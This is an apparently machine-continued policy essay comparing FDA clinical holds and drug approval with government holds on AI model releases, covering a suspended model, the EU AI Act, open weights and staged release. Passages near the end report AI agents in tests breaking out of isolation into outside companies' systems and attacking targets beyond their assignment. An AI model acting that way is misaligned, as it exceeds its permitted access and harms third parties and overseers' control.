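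The suspension was harder on users than the GPT-4o rollback had been. Open Fable sessions ended in errors, and software calling the model stopped getting answers, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised business customers to find every tool that called the model and check whether their contracts and industry rules allowed a substitute. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds only to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June, and that some Americans complained they had received nothing. When Fable came back, subscribers got fewer included days than Anthropic had promised, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers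 get fewer free days*. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine programming.

The withdrawal would probably have done much more harm if Fable had been out for longer than three days. Few businesses could have come to depend on it by then, and Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 was still available. After a year, many more would have built products around it. So delaying a release can still be useful even when a hosted model can be withdrawn later, because withdrawal does more harm as more people rely on the model.

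### The legal basis for the Fable order

According to Rozenshtein, the government acted under export control law, which it had never before used to control access to an AI model. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

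The law fits a hosted model badly. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several problems with it. One regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. A more fundamental problem is that someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer while the weights stay on the server, so it is doubtful that anything has been exported. The Commerce Department might reply that people can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, but under the department's own earlier rules, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June.

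Anthropic complied but objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of one narrow flaw. It said it supported a power to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes FDA-style approval, also thought the FDA's established process compared well with this one, because nobody knew what had made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

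The FDA can impose a clinical hold just as suddenly, but only on published grounds, and it must explain the hold and answer the sponsor by set deadlines. Anthropic received a letter that gave no specific reasons and then negotiated. Anthropic had still received an order, whereas OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

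### The European Commission's power over market access

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the power took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

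Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as the most extreme measures available. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a formal dialogue with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. The Commission says its AI Office, which handles enforcement, will start with technical talks and use its formal powers when those are not enough. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, expects withdrawal requests only in serious cases.

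The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and these definitions match two of the meanings of stopping. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, and recall takes it out of service for those who already have it. The provider of a hosted model can do both for its European users, much as Anthropic did for all users.

The provider of an open-weight model can stop supplying it but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines a model as available on the market even when it is supplied free, as long as the supply is part of the company's business, so the Commission could ask the company to close its download page to Europeans. But the Commission addresses its requests to providers, and people who have already downloaded the model usually aren't providers. The company doesn't know who most of them are and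 can't disable their copies, even if it complies with the request immediately.

American export law has a similar gap. It exempts software that is already widely disseminated, as the Harvard Law Review notes, so it would be least useful once weights are public.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Published weights and a description of the model's structure together make up the whole working model, and every copy is as good as the original. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as hardware that inspectors can track by serial number, and copied files have none.

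Meta was unable to withdraw the weights of its LLaMA language models after they leaked in 2023. It had announced the models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters, that February and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that were helping to spread the files, but copies kept circulating, and within days programmers had a version running on ordinary laptops. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

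Meta could not get the leaked files back, but that doesn't show that they did much harm. People had warned of large amounts of spam and fraud, but it is hard to trace any particular disaster to the leaked model, and plenty of useful research built on it. A mistake is worse when it can't be reversed, but many irreversible choices turn out fine.

Governments could still reduce the use of a published model. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies. An order to those companies and to the main download sites would cut off most casual users. It would do much less to stop a criminal group or foreign government that had saved a copy.

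If nobody can take the weights back, the next best thing would be to publish weights whose safeguards are hard to remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that seemed to keep safeguards in place through extensive retraining. In work presented in 2025, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined that method and another, and found that neither was as durable as its developers had claimed. Small changes to the test conditions could make the protection fail.

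A more promising approach is to keep the dangerous material out of the training data. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, did this with text about biological threats for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The protection lasted through as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far longer than earlier safeguards had, and the models' general abilities did not noticeably suffer. These were small models, and the researchers did not claim that filtering was enough by itself. Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, still found that safeguards on open-weight models were easier to remove than those on hosted ones.

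### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed an irreversible choice of this kind, whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. The land's value was uncertain, but more would be known about it later. They showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to wait, even for someone who is not averse to risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages, and treats those as certain, will choose the irreversible option too often.

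An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a model. Suppose there are two periods and a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. A hosted model brings society a benefit of 8 units per period and an open-weight one brings 10, since people can also study it, alter it and run it privately. If the model is dangerous, it does 60 units of harm in each period that people can use it. After the first period, everyone learns whether it is dangerous. A developer who has kept the weights private can then publish them if the model is safe, or shut the model off if it is dangerous.

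| First-period choice | Total if safe | Total if dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 − 120 = −100 | 8 |
| Host the model, then decide | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 − 60 = −52 | 11 |
| Hold the model back, then decide | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 9 |

Hosting first is best on average only because the developer can use what it learns. A developer who learned nothing in the first period and then published anyway would get an average of 6 units, against 8 for publishing at once, so hosting first gives up 2 units of benefit. Using what it learns gains the developer an average of 5 units, because in the 10% of cases where the model is dangerous, shutting it off avoids 60 units of harm and gives up 10 of benefit.

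In general, hosting first beats immediate publication if

$$q\,p\,(H - b) > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, $q$ is the chance that the first period reveals the danger if there is one, $H$ is the harm per period, $b$ is the benefit of open weights per period, and $c$ is what society loses by hosting instead of publishing in the first period. With these numbers, $q$ has to be above 40%. Waiting for evidence is pointless if the evidence is unlikely to come, so the case for hosting first depends on how well the developer can monitor use.

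In the same example, holding the model back completely would be the best option if the chance of danger were 20%, because even one period of hosted use would do more harm than good on average. The expected value would be 8 for holding the model back, 4 for hosting it first and −4 for publishing it. These figures favour holding back because they assume that testers would learn as much during a hold as they would from real use.

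In one respect, the numbers also understate the harm of publication relative to hosting, because they are based on the assumption that a dangerous model does the same harm in either form. A hosted model would probably do less, since its developer can block requests and ban users. On the other hand, the numbers don't account for the possibility that somebody else publishes a similar model in the meantime.

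### The added-risk argument

People who defend open weights argue that the right measure of danger is added risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with a new model than with what they can already get. If a fraudster can write the same letter with an older model, withholding the new one doesn't protect anyone from that letter. If rivals will soon publish something just as capable, withholding the model protects people only until then, while researchers and small companies go without it.

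In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for assessing the risk that open-weight models add. For any alleged danger, they ask how serious it was before these models, how well existing defences cope, and what evidence there is that the models make it worse. Few of the studies they reviewed had answered all these questions. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, also used added risk as its standard and recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being.

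Developers of hosted models also use this argument. Anthropic's main defence of Fable was that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If that is right, shutting Fable off did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But the government could have repeated them in a few days, and a regulator ought to repeat such tests before deciding to hold a model back.

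The suspension also gives users a reason to prefer open weights, because nobody could have switched off a model that customers were running on their own machines. A company that built its products on Fable might see an advantage in weights that can't be withdrawn. Britain's AI minister responded to the shutdown by raising the question of technological sovereignty.

The added-risk argument is right about what a hold can achieve, but it depends heavily on which model the new one is compared with. Suppose that each of ten releases makes attacks 5% more damaging than the one before. Together they make attacks 63% more damaging. A regulator that compares each new model only with the latest one could approve all ten without ever deciding that the total was acceptable.

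Comparing an open-weight model with a hosted one can also mislead. OpenAI found that even a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss fell short of o3, but OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and could withdraw it. An attacker may be better off with a slightly weaker model that has no classifiers or logs. OpenAI also made the fairer comparison, with other open-weight models, and concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what those models could do in biology.

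### How far a four-month lag goes

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If so, holding back a leading model keeps its abilities out of general circulation for only about that long. Defenders of open weights can fairly argue that this is a short delay to weigh against the drawbacks of a hold.

The four-month lag is still four times as long as the FDA's thirty days. A thirty-day hold on a leading model would usually end well before an open-weight rival caught up, so the lag is a much better argument against holds of six months or a year. Four months can also be useful to defenders. When Anthropic gave a few companies early access to Mythos in April 2026, the lag implied that attackers might have an open-weight equivalent by about August, so the companies could use the time in between to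 repair their software.

The estimate concerns general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill may be shorter or longer, as Fable and Mythos illustrate. If Anthropic's tests are right, there was no lag for the simple flaws in the Amazon report. Anthropic also claims that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at the hardest attacks, and an average over many tasks is little help in predicting when an open-weight model will match it.

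Four months is also the gap between the best model of any kind and the best open-weight one. If a developer withheld the weights of a model as capable as the best hosted one, attackers would probably have to wait about that long for an open-weight equivalent. Most open-weight releases are less ambitious. If a model is only slightly ahead of other open-weight models, a competitor may match it within weeks, so holding it back achieves much less. The defenders' argument is therefore stronger for ordinary releases than for the ones that would worry a regulator most.

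The two-period example can take account of rivals. Let $r$ be the chance that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model by the start of the second period, whatever anyone has learned by then. Shutting off the first model then prevents second-period harm only if no rival has done so, and the condition for hosting first becomes

$$(1 - r)\,q\,p\,(H - b) > c$$

With the earlier numbers, and a first period that is certain to reveal any danger, hosting first is better as long as $r$ is below 60%. Much depends on whether the evidence arrives before the rival's model does. If each period lasts four months and the rival is on schedule, its model appears just as the second period starts, and immediate publication is better by 2 units. If each period lasts two months, the rival's model appears too late to matter, and hosting first is better by 3 units.

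A hold in one country may not bind that rival. The Commerce Department can stop an American company from publishing weights, but it has no such authority over Moonshot AI, and the European Commission controls only access to its own market. Still, the example may be too pessimistic in assuming that the rival publishes regardless of what the first period reveals. If two months of hosted use showed that a model had helped someone carry out a serious attack, developers and governments elsewhere would have a reason to delay releases there.

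## Which stage of drug testing a model release resembles

A clinical hold can stop the first few dozen people from taking a new drug. Millions take it only years later, after several more rounds of trials and a separate FDA decision to approve it for sale. Critics can therefore argue that a model release should be compared to that later approval, because opening a model to the public looks like putting a drug on sale.

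The charge is mostly right about a general release, but it is awkward for opponents of AI regulation. A sponsor needs the FDA's explicit permission to sell a drug, so marketing approval is a precedent for more control over AI companies than the hold is. The charge also leaves out the smaller stages that many models go through before general release, some of which look much more like trials.

### From the first dose to the pharmacy

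A successful drug usually goes through these stages.

| Stage | Main question | People who take the drug | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the first IND | Is the planned study reasonably safe? | None | Up to 30 days |
| Phase 1 | How does the body handle the drug, and which doses cause side effects? | 20 to 80 | Several months |
| Phase 2 | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common short-term risks? | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years |
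| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks in a larger and more varied group? | Several hundred to several thousand | One to four years |
| Review for marketing approval | Has the sponsor shown that the drug is safe and effective? | Nobody new | 6 to 10 months |
| Sale | Which rarer or slower harms appear? | Up to millions | No fixed end |

The review time comes from *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA starts counting review time only after a two-month check that the application is complete.

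By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25% to 30% from Phase 3, so only about 6% get through all three. The FDA can let a first study start by default partly because it will have more chances to stop the drug, with better evidence each time. The critics' best point is that a government that let a model go to a billion users by default would have no later review to rely on.

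The FDA can also put later studies on hold. *Certified Safe* describes each phase as needing approval through an IND, which overstates what the sponsor has to wait for. Under section 312.30 of the FDA's regulations, a sponsor whose IND is already in effect can begin the next study once it has sent the agency the plan and an ethics board has approved it, without another thirty-day wait.

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA must generally offer the company a hearing before withdrawing approval against its wishes. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval at once if the drug is an imminent hazard, as happened in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug. Companies usually withdraw dangerous drugs themselves, as Merck did with rofecoxib. Under American law, selling a drug is harder to start than testing it, and also harder for the government to stop.

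Congress introduced the approval requirement gradually. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed over 100 people because it contained a poison used in antifreeze. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but they could sell a drug if the FDA did not object within sixty days, a period the agency could extend. Congress did not require explicit approval and proof that a drug works until 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. So for 24 years companies could sell new drugs to the public unless the FDA objected, just as they can still begin first human studies unless it objects.

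*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a blog post responding to Kevin Hassett's remark about proving models safe, argues against copying marketing approval. Its example is beta blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after Europeans had them, a delay that some experts estimate caused thousands of deaths a year. It also notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas an AI model may come and go in 10 to 15 months.

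That is a serious objection to copying the FDA's full process. It is much weaker against a thirty-day review, which would take up 7% to 10% of such a model's life. But the FDA's approval is worth having because of the trials, which account for most of the years. A government that copied only the review would avoid most of the delay but would also lose most of the evidence, unless testing a model can produce useful evidence much faster than testing a drug.

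### What approval regulation assumes

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what would have to be true of AI for FDA-style approval to work. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before a further step, such as release, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step.

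Some rules only require testing or only control who may enter a market. Drug approval does both, and each part strengthens the other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers, and the regulator can set standards for the tests because companies need its permission. Drug companies also make more money from new drugs than from old ones, which discourages them from cheating on one application and putting future ones at risk. *Certified Safe* expects AI developers to have a similar incentive, since rivals overtake the best models within about a year.

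All this depends on conditions that drugs mostly meet, the most basic being that the regulator can identify the product. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. A model changes with further training, and it can do more when someone connects it to new software tools. Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified model becomes a new one that needs its own approval. It is also hard to know whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

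The regulator must also be able to see that testing takes place. Drug trials involve hospitals, ethics boards and outside statisticians, so a sponsor would struggle to hide one. AI developers can test in private and choose what to disclose. Even the FDA has trouble enforcing some of its demands. Five years after the new drugs of 2008 were approved, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. Carpenter and Ezell also compare AI with banking, where American government agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had about 30 staff in 2026.

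Finally, the regulator must know what to look for. Doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, and the FDA can estimate from trial data how often a drug causes it. People can describe some harms from AI but have no good basis for estimating their probability, and other harms may not have occurred to anyone. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators stress-tested mortgage lenders but did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell worry that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, has the same bias towards dangers people have already thought of.

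They consider poorly defined risks and weak enforcement the greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI, but not permanent ones. They note that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and suggest that regulators could learn what to test from lighter rules, such as requirements to report incidents. But they acknowledge that the worst harms might happen before anyone has learned enough from this gradual approach.

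Poorly defined risks are a bigger problem for approval than for a hold, because an official who approves a model has to judge that it is safe enough overall, while one who imposes a hold can point to a specific danger or a missing test. But the FDA can also hold a study because it has too little information, and someone could say the same about any advanced model. If regulators applied that ground loosely, they could delay every release indefinitely. To avoid this, they would have to name the missing evidence, as the FDA does when it lists the deficiencies in an IND, and ask only for evidence the developer could produce.

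### Proposals for an earlier or later gate

Several proposals would put the government's decision at a different point from the clinical hold. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, would put it just before a model goes on the market. Stein and Dunlop interviewed 20 experts and took as their example the FDA's treatment of the riskiest (Class III) medical devices rather than drugs. Developers would need regulators' approval to sell the most capable general-purpose models, and some high-risk uses would need separate approval. Developers would also have to give notice of large training runs and submit to outside audits.

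Stein and Dunlop choose market entry as the gate because risks can start to spread widely at that point. They recognise that the FDA mostly judges a device for a narrow use, so its methods could miss unexpected abilities in a general-purpose model. In *An FDA for AI?*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Dunlop also argued for a slower rollout with early access for researchers, because a company that tests on the general public has trouble undoing its mistakes. Stein compared clinical trials with sandboxing, or studying a model in a controlled setting before release.

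The AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach fits best one step later, when a company builds a model into a particular product. A regulator can check whether a medical chatbot gives accurate advice, but may never be able to list in advance every harm the underlying model could cause. For the model itself, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators treat risks to the whole banking system. Its argument is good for products with a definite purpose, but an attacker can use a general-purpose model to break into networks without a specialised product, and a review of products would not catch that danger.

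Other writers want a gate before the model exists. *Certified Safe* takes most of its design from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. The process would cover models whose training takes more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and it would go roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts what it will be able to do at several points along the way, and shows that its data centres are secure. Training can begin only with the regulator's authorization.
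2. During training, the regulator compares the model's abilities with the predictions and can order a pause if they differ too much. The two sides also agree on what the finished model must satisfy and how to test it.
3. After training, the developer runs the tests, and the regulator repeats some of them.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document setting out where and how the developer may deploy it.

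*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also suggests that regulators could eventually approve large training runs in advance, as they do some high-risk biological experiments, and then decide separately on release.

Drug law has no equivalent of requiring permission to train a model, since a chemist can ordinarily make a new molecule without asking the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell give one reason why AI might need such a requirement. Few people would want to steal a failed drug, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has a working product. On this view, the clinical hold comes too late to be a complete precedent for AI, although the critics charge that it comes too early.

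### Five stages of exposure to a model

Breaking "release" into stages makes these disagreements easier to handle. The table roughly matches five AI stages with drug stages and scores them on the four features in the exposure objection.

| AI stage | Closest drug stage | Are few people exposed? | Do they consent? | Can the developer monitor them? | Can the developer end exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
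| Laboratory evaluation | Laboratory and animal tests | Yes, if the test is sealed | Nobody needs to, if the test is sealed | Yes, if staff read the records | Yes |
| Internal use | Phase 1 | Yes, at most a few thousand staff | Partly. Staff know the model is new but may feel unable to refuse it | Yes | Yes |
| Selected partners | Phase 2 or 3 | Mostly | Partners do, outsiders do not | Mostly | Yes, within hours |
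| General hosted access | Sale after marketing approval | No | Barely. Users accept terms that few of them read | Partly. The developer sees conversations but not their consequences | Yes, but with more disruption as people come to depend on the model |
| Published weights | Sale of a drug that nobody could recall | No | No | Hardly | No |

Many more people are exposed to a model when it moves from selected partners to general access, but the developer keeps the power to end exposure until it publishes the weights. A developer that publishes a new model's weights without hosting it first exposes many people and gives up that power on the same day. Outsiders do not consent at any stage in which the model can affect them.

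The exposure objection therefore fits the last row well but the second and third rows poorly. A government that wanted to stay close to the clinical hold would use its power during internal and partner access, when it could still stop a model from being released more widely. A power to block general access or the publication of weights would be closer to marketing approval, whatever the government called it.

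### Staged release as a substitute for trials

A developer can restore some of the conditions of a trial by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that was very weak by today's standards. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version with about 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November.

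Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with researchers at four institutions. A Cornell group asked people how credible they found the model's texts. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the version half its size, which scored 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse.

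GPT-2's release resembled the increasing doses of a Phase 1 study more than the growing groups of later trials, because anyone could download every version, but the early ones were weaker. OpenAI could not take back a version it had released, but it could withhold the next one. Two graduate students at Brown University weakened that control in August by publishing their own copy of the full model. The nine-month release produced some useful studies, but OpenAI's schedule did not determine when the public got the technology.

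Anthropic used a different method for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. They were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this. Anthropic asked its partners to share what they learned and promised to publish a report within 90 days.

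Mozilla soon reported that the model had helped it fix 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. An older Anthropic model had found 22 for an earlier version, though perhaps with less effort. Mozilla's result was good evidence that the model could find flaws in real software, and the fixes protected Firefox's users. But Anthropic chose the partners largely to give defenders a head start. Security engineers at large companies are very different from the public, so their experience is weak evidence of how a lonely teenager or a fraudster would use the model. The executive order of June 2026 also includes a step for trusted partners, with much the same strengths and limits.

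OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk under its own rules. Two days later it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said paying ChatGPT subscribers and business customers would get it "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. In a drug trial, by contrast, the small group would receive the same dose planned for everyone else.

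On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of an earlier version of Astra without OpenAI's hacking safeguards. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have known these results before the rollout, but the first outside organisations had been using Astra for more than three weeks when the results became public. A few days between release to a small group and release to millions of subscribers is enough to find an obvious fault, but hardly enough for anyone outside the company to study the evidence.

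A slower schedule could do what the growing size of drug trials does. By the rule of three, a clean result in $n$ people leaves open a harm rate of up to $3/n$. If the next group is $k$ times as large, the number of people harmed at that rate is

$$\frac{3}{n} \times kn = 3k$$

which does not depend on $n$. A developer could start with 3,000 unharmed testers and multiply the number of users by ten at each step. It would reach 1.2 billion people in six steps, and an undetected harm would affect about 30 people per step at the highest rate left open. With two weeks between steps, the release would take ten weeks. Doubling the number each time would lower the figure to 6 people, but it would take 19 steps and 36 weeks.

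The calculation works only for harms that affect users separately and that the developer can recognise within two weeks. Choosing at random which users move to the new model first would also give the developer a comparison group. But a slow schedule does little to stop a capable attacker, who may be among the first 30,000 users.

### Whether small stages stay small

The early rows of the table depend on the developer keeping the model away from everyone else. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in the test had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations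 during misconfigured tests, some as early as April.

The people who ran these tests had not meant to expose any outsiders. A drug being tested in mice does not spread beyond the laboratory, so animal testing is a poor parallel for laboratory evaluation of AI agents. A closer medical parallel is research on a live virus, such as the trial of the new polio vaccine whose first volunteers stayed in a closed compound.

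Monitoring also worked less well than the developers' access to records would suggest, since records of what a model does are of little use until somebody checks them. Hugging Face, which was attacked from 11 to 13 July, discovered the attack before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Unauthorised people can also gain access to a model released only to selected partners. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without authorisation through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic said it was investigating. Nobody reported serious harm, but Anthropic had selected each partner partly to prevent such access.

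These failures affected a few organisations, and the developers could shut down the agents once they understood what was happening. The failures therefore do not show that small stages are as risky as general release, but a rule that applies only at public release would have missed them.

### Holding a model before testing or internal use

The FDA can impose a hold before anyone takes a drug because the first dose is when the study begins to put people at risk. If AI regulators followed the same reasoning, public release would matter less than the first time a model can act on people or computers outside the test. For a modern agent, this may happen during internal use or an evaluation, months before the public hears of it.

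Internal use is a strong candidate for a hold. Staff may use a more capable version than the public will get, with fewer safeguards, and they may give it access to valuable systems. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reviewed an early version of the model for 24 hours before staff could use it widely, to make sure it would not damage internal systems. A government reviewer could do little in a day, but Anthropic's review shows that a developer can treat internal use as a separate decision from public release.

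A hold on testing itself is harder to justify. Developers test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so they could not give a regulator the results before being allowed to run the tests. They also test many versions of a model during training, and a thirty-day wait for each version would slow careful testing so much that some developers would do less of it.

American rules for dangerous germs and toxins suggest a better approach to tests. A laboratory that wants to keep certain viruses, bacteria or toxins must register with the government, meet security and containment standards, and accept inspections. It can then do most experiments without seeking approval, although a few especially risky kinds need it in advance. AI regulators could similarly set standards for isolating models under test and require developers to report any escape promptly. They could reserve holds for tests that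 connect a model to live outside systems, or for developers whose isolation has failed.

A developer could still use a model in secret. *Certified Safe* calls unauthorised internal deployment a "deep" challenge, meaning one that needs significant further work for approval regulation to succeed. It recommends protecting employees who report violations, and notes that the large training runs behind such models are fairly easy to detect. A regulator who knows that a company has trained a large model could at least ask how its staff are using it. The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring testing before internal use.

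Two separate thirty-day reviews, one before internal use and another before release, would take up 13% to 20% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. A single filing modeled on the IND could avoid this. A drug sponsor files an IND once and adds to it for each later study. An AI developer could likewise file before internal use and add a plan each time it wanted to widen access, and the regulator could impose a hold at any step. General access and published weights would still need more than a notice, because the equivalent stages for a drug come after marketing approval.

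## The thirty-day clock, the rule when it runs out and the burden of proof

A government review of AI models before wider release needs rules for how long the review may take, what happens if the reviewer hasn't answered by then, and who must prove what. For a first human study, the FDA has thirty days to review the plan, the study may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond, and the agency needs to give only a brief reason to stop it. Most of this procedure would work just as well for a mass release, despite the exposure objection that such a light procedure is acceptable only because trials are small. The exception is the default to proceed, which is harder to defend when many more people are exposed.

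### Notice, clock, reasons and a way out

The FDA can stop a study before it starts because the sponsor has to file an IND first. American law also requires advance notice of much larger undertakings. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and then wait, usually for thirty days. A company that wants to make a new chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least ninety days beforehand.

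A fixed clock protects the sponsor from a regulator who never answers. An open-ended wait does more harm when more people want the product, so a mass release needs a clock at least as much as a trial does. The right length depends mainly on how fast reviewers can learn something useful, and with access to a model they can learn a lot in thirty days.

When the FDA states its reasons for a hold, the sponsor knows what to fix, and the procedure for lifting the hold requires the FDA to reply once the sponsor has fixed it. Anthropic had neither protection when the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5, and both matter more when millions of customers are waiting.

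Merger review also has a default to proceed. If the antitrust agencies do nothing for thirty days, two companies can merge even if the deal affects every mobile phone customer in the country. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents, but they need a court order to block the merger. So the law can apply this default even when many people are exposed.

Congress abandoned that rule for new chemicals, however. Under a 1976 law, a company could start production if the EPA had not acted by the end of the review period. Since 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding on each chemical before production can start. If it misses the deadline, the company normally gets its fee back but still has to wait. The kind of harm seems to matter more here than the number of people affected. A bad merger mostly costs people money, and a court can sometimes break up the company afterwards, whereas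 a persistent chemical can poison people who never bought it and can't be recovered once it spreads.

### Comparing losses at the deadline

Suppose the deadline arrives and the regulator has not objected. Letting the activity proceed is better on average if

$$pH < C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the drug or model is dangerous, $H$ is the harm it would do if so, and $C$ is the cost of delaying it further, say by a month. This assumes that another month would reveal any danger. If the chance of that is only $q$, the left side becomes $qpH$, which makes proceeding more attractive.

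The table uses illustrative figures and counts harm and benefit in serious injuries caused or prevented. The trial has 60 subjects, and there is a 5% chance that the drug is dangerous and injures ten of them. If the drug works, it will eventually prevent 1,000 injuries a year, or about 83 a month. Only about 6% of drugs get through all three phases, so a month's delay results in five more injuries on average.

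The hosted model has 1.2 billion users and a 1% chance of a flaw that would injure one user in 10,000 within a month, after which the developer would withdraw it. The model prevents one more injury a month for every 400,000 users than the model people already have, perhaps by giving better medical advice.

| | Chance of danger | Injuries if dangerous | Average injuries from proceeding | Average injuries from a month's delay |
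|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-person trial | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Release to 1.2 billion | 1% | 120,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |

Proceeding is better in both cases, but by a wider margin for the trial. The harm from a trial can fall on only 60 people, while the harm from delay falls on all the patients who might eventually need the drug. A mass release lacks this advantage because the model's harms and benefits reach the same users. This difference is the best support for the exposure objection as it applies to the default.

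The FDA, though, decides holds by asking whether the risk to the subjects is unreasonable, not by this kind of sum. With these figures, the sum would favor starting the trial even if the chance of danger were 40%, since four expected injuries are fewer than five. An ethics board would be very unlikely to accept that, because it would mean sacrificing volunteers for future patients. A regulator who protected AI users as carefully would hold some models whose release the sum would favor.

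### Why the number of users can cancel out

Gary Marcus's main reason for wanting a review was that a hundred million people might be exposed. But a delay also keeps the benefits from those hundred million people. If there are $N$ users, a dangerous model injures a share $h$ of them, and a month's use prevents injuries to a share $b$, proceeding is better when

$$phN < bN$$

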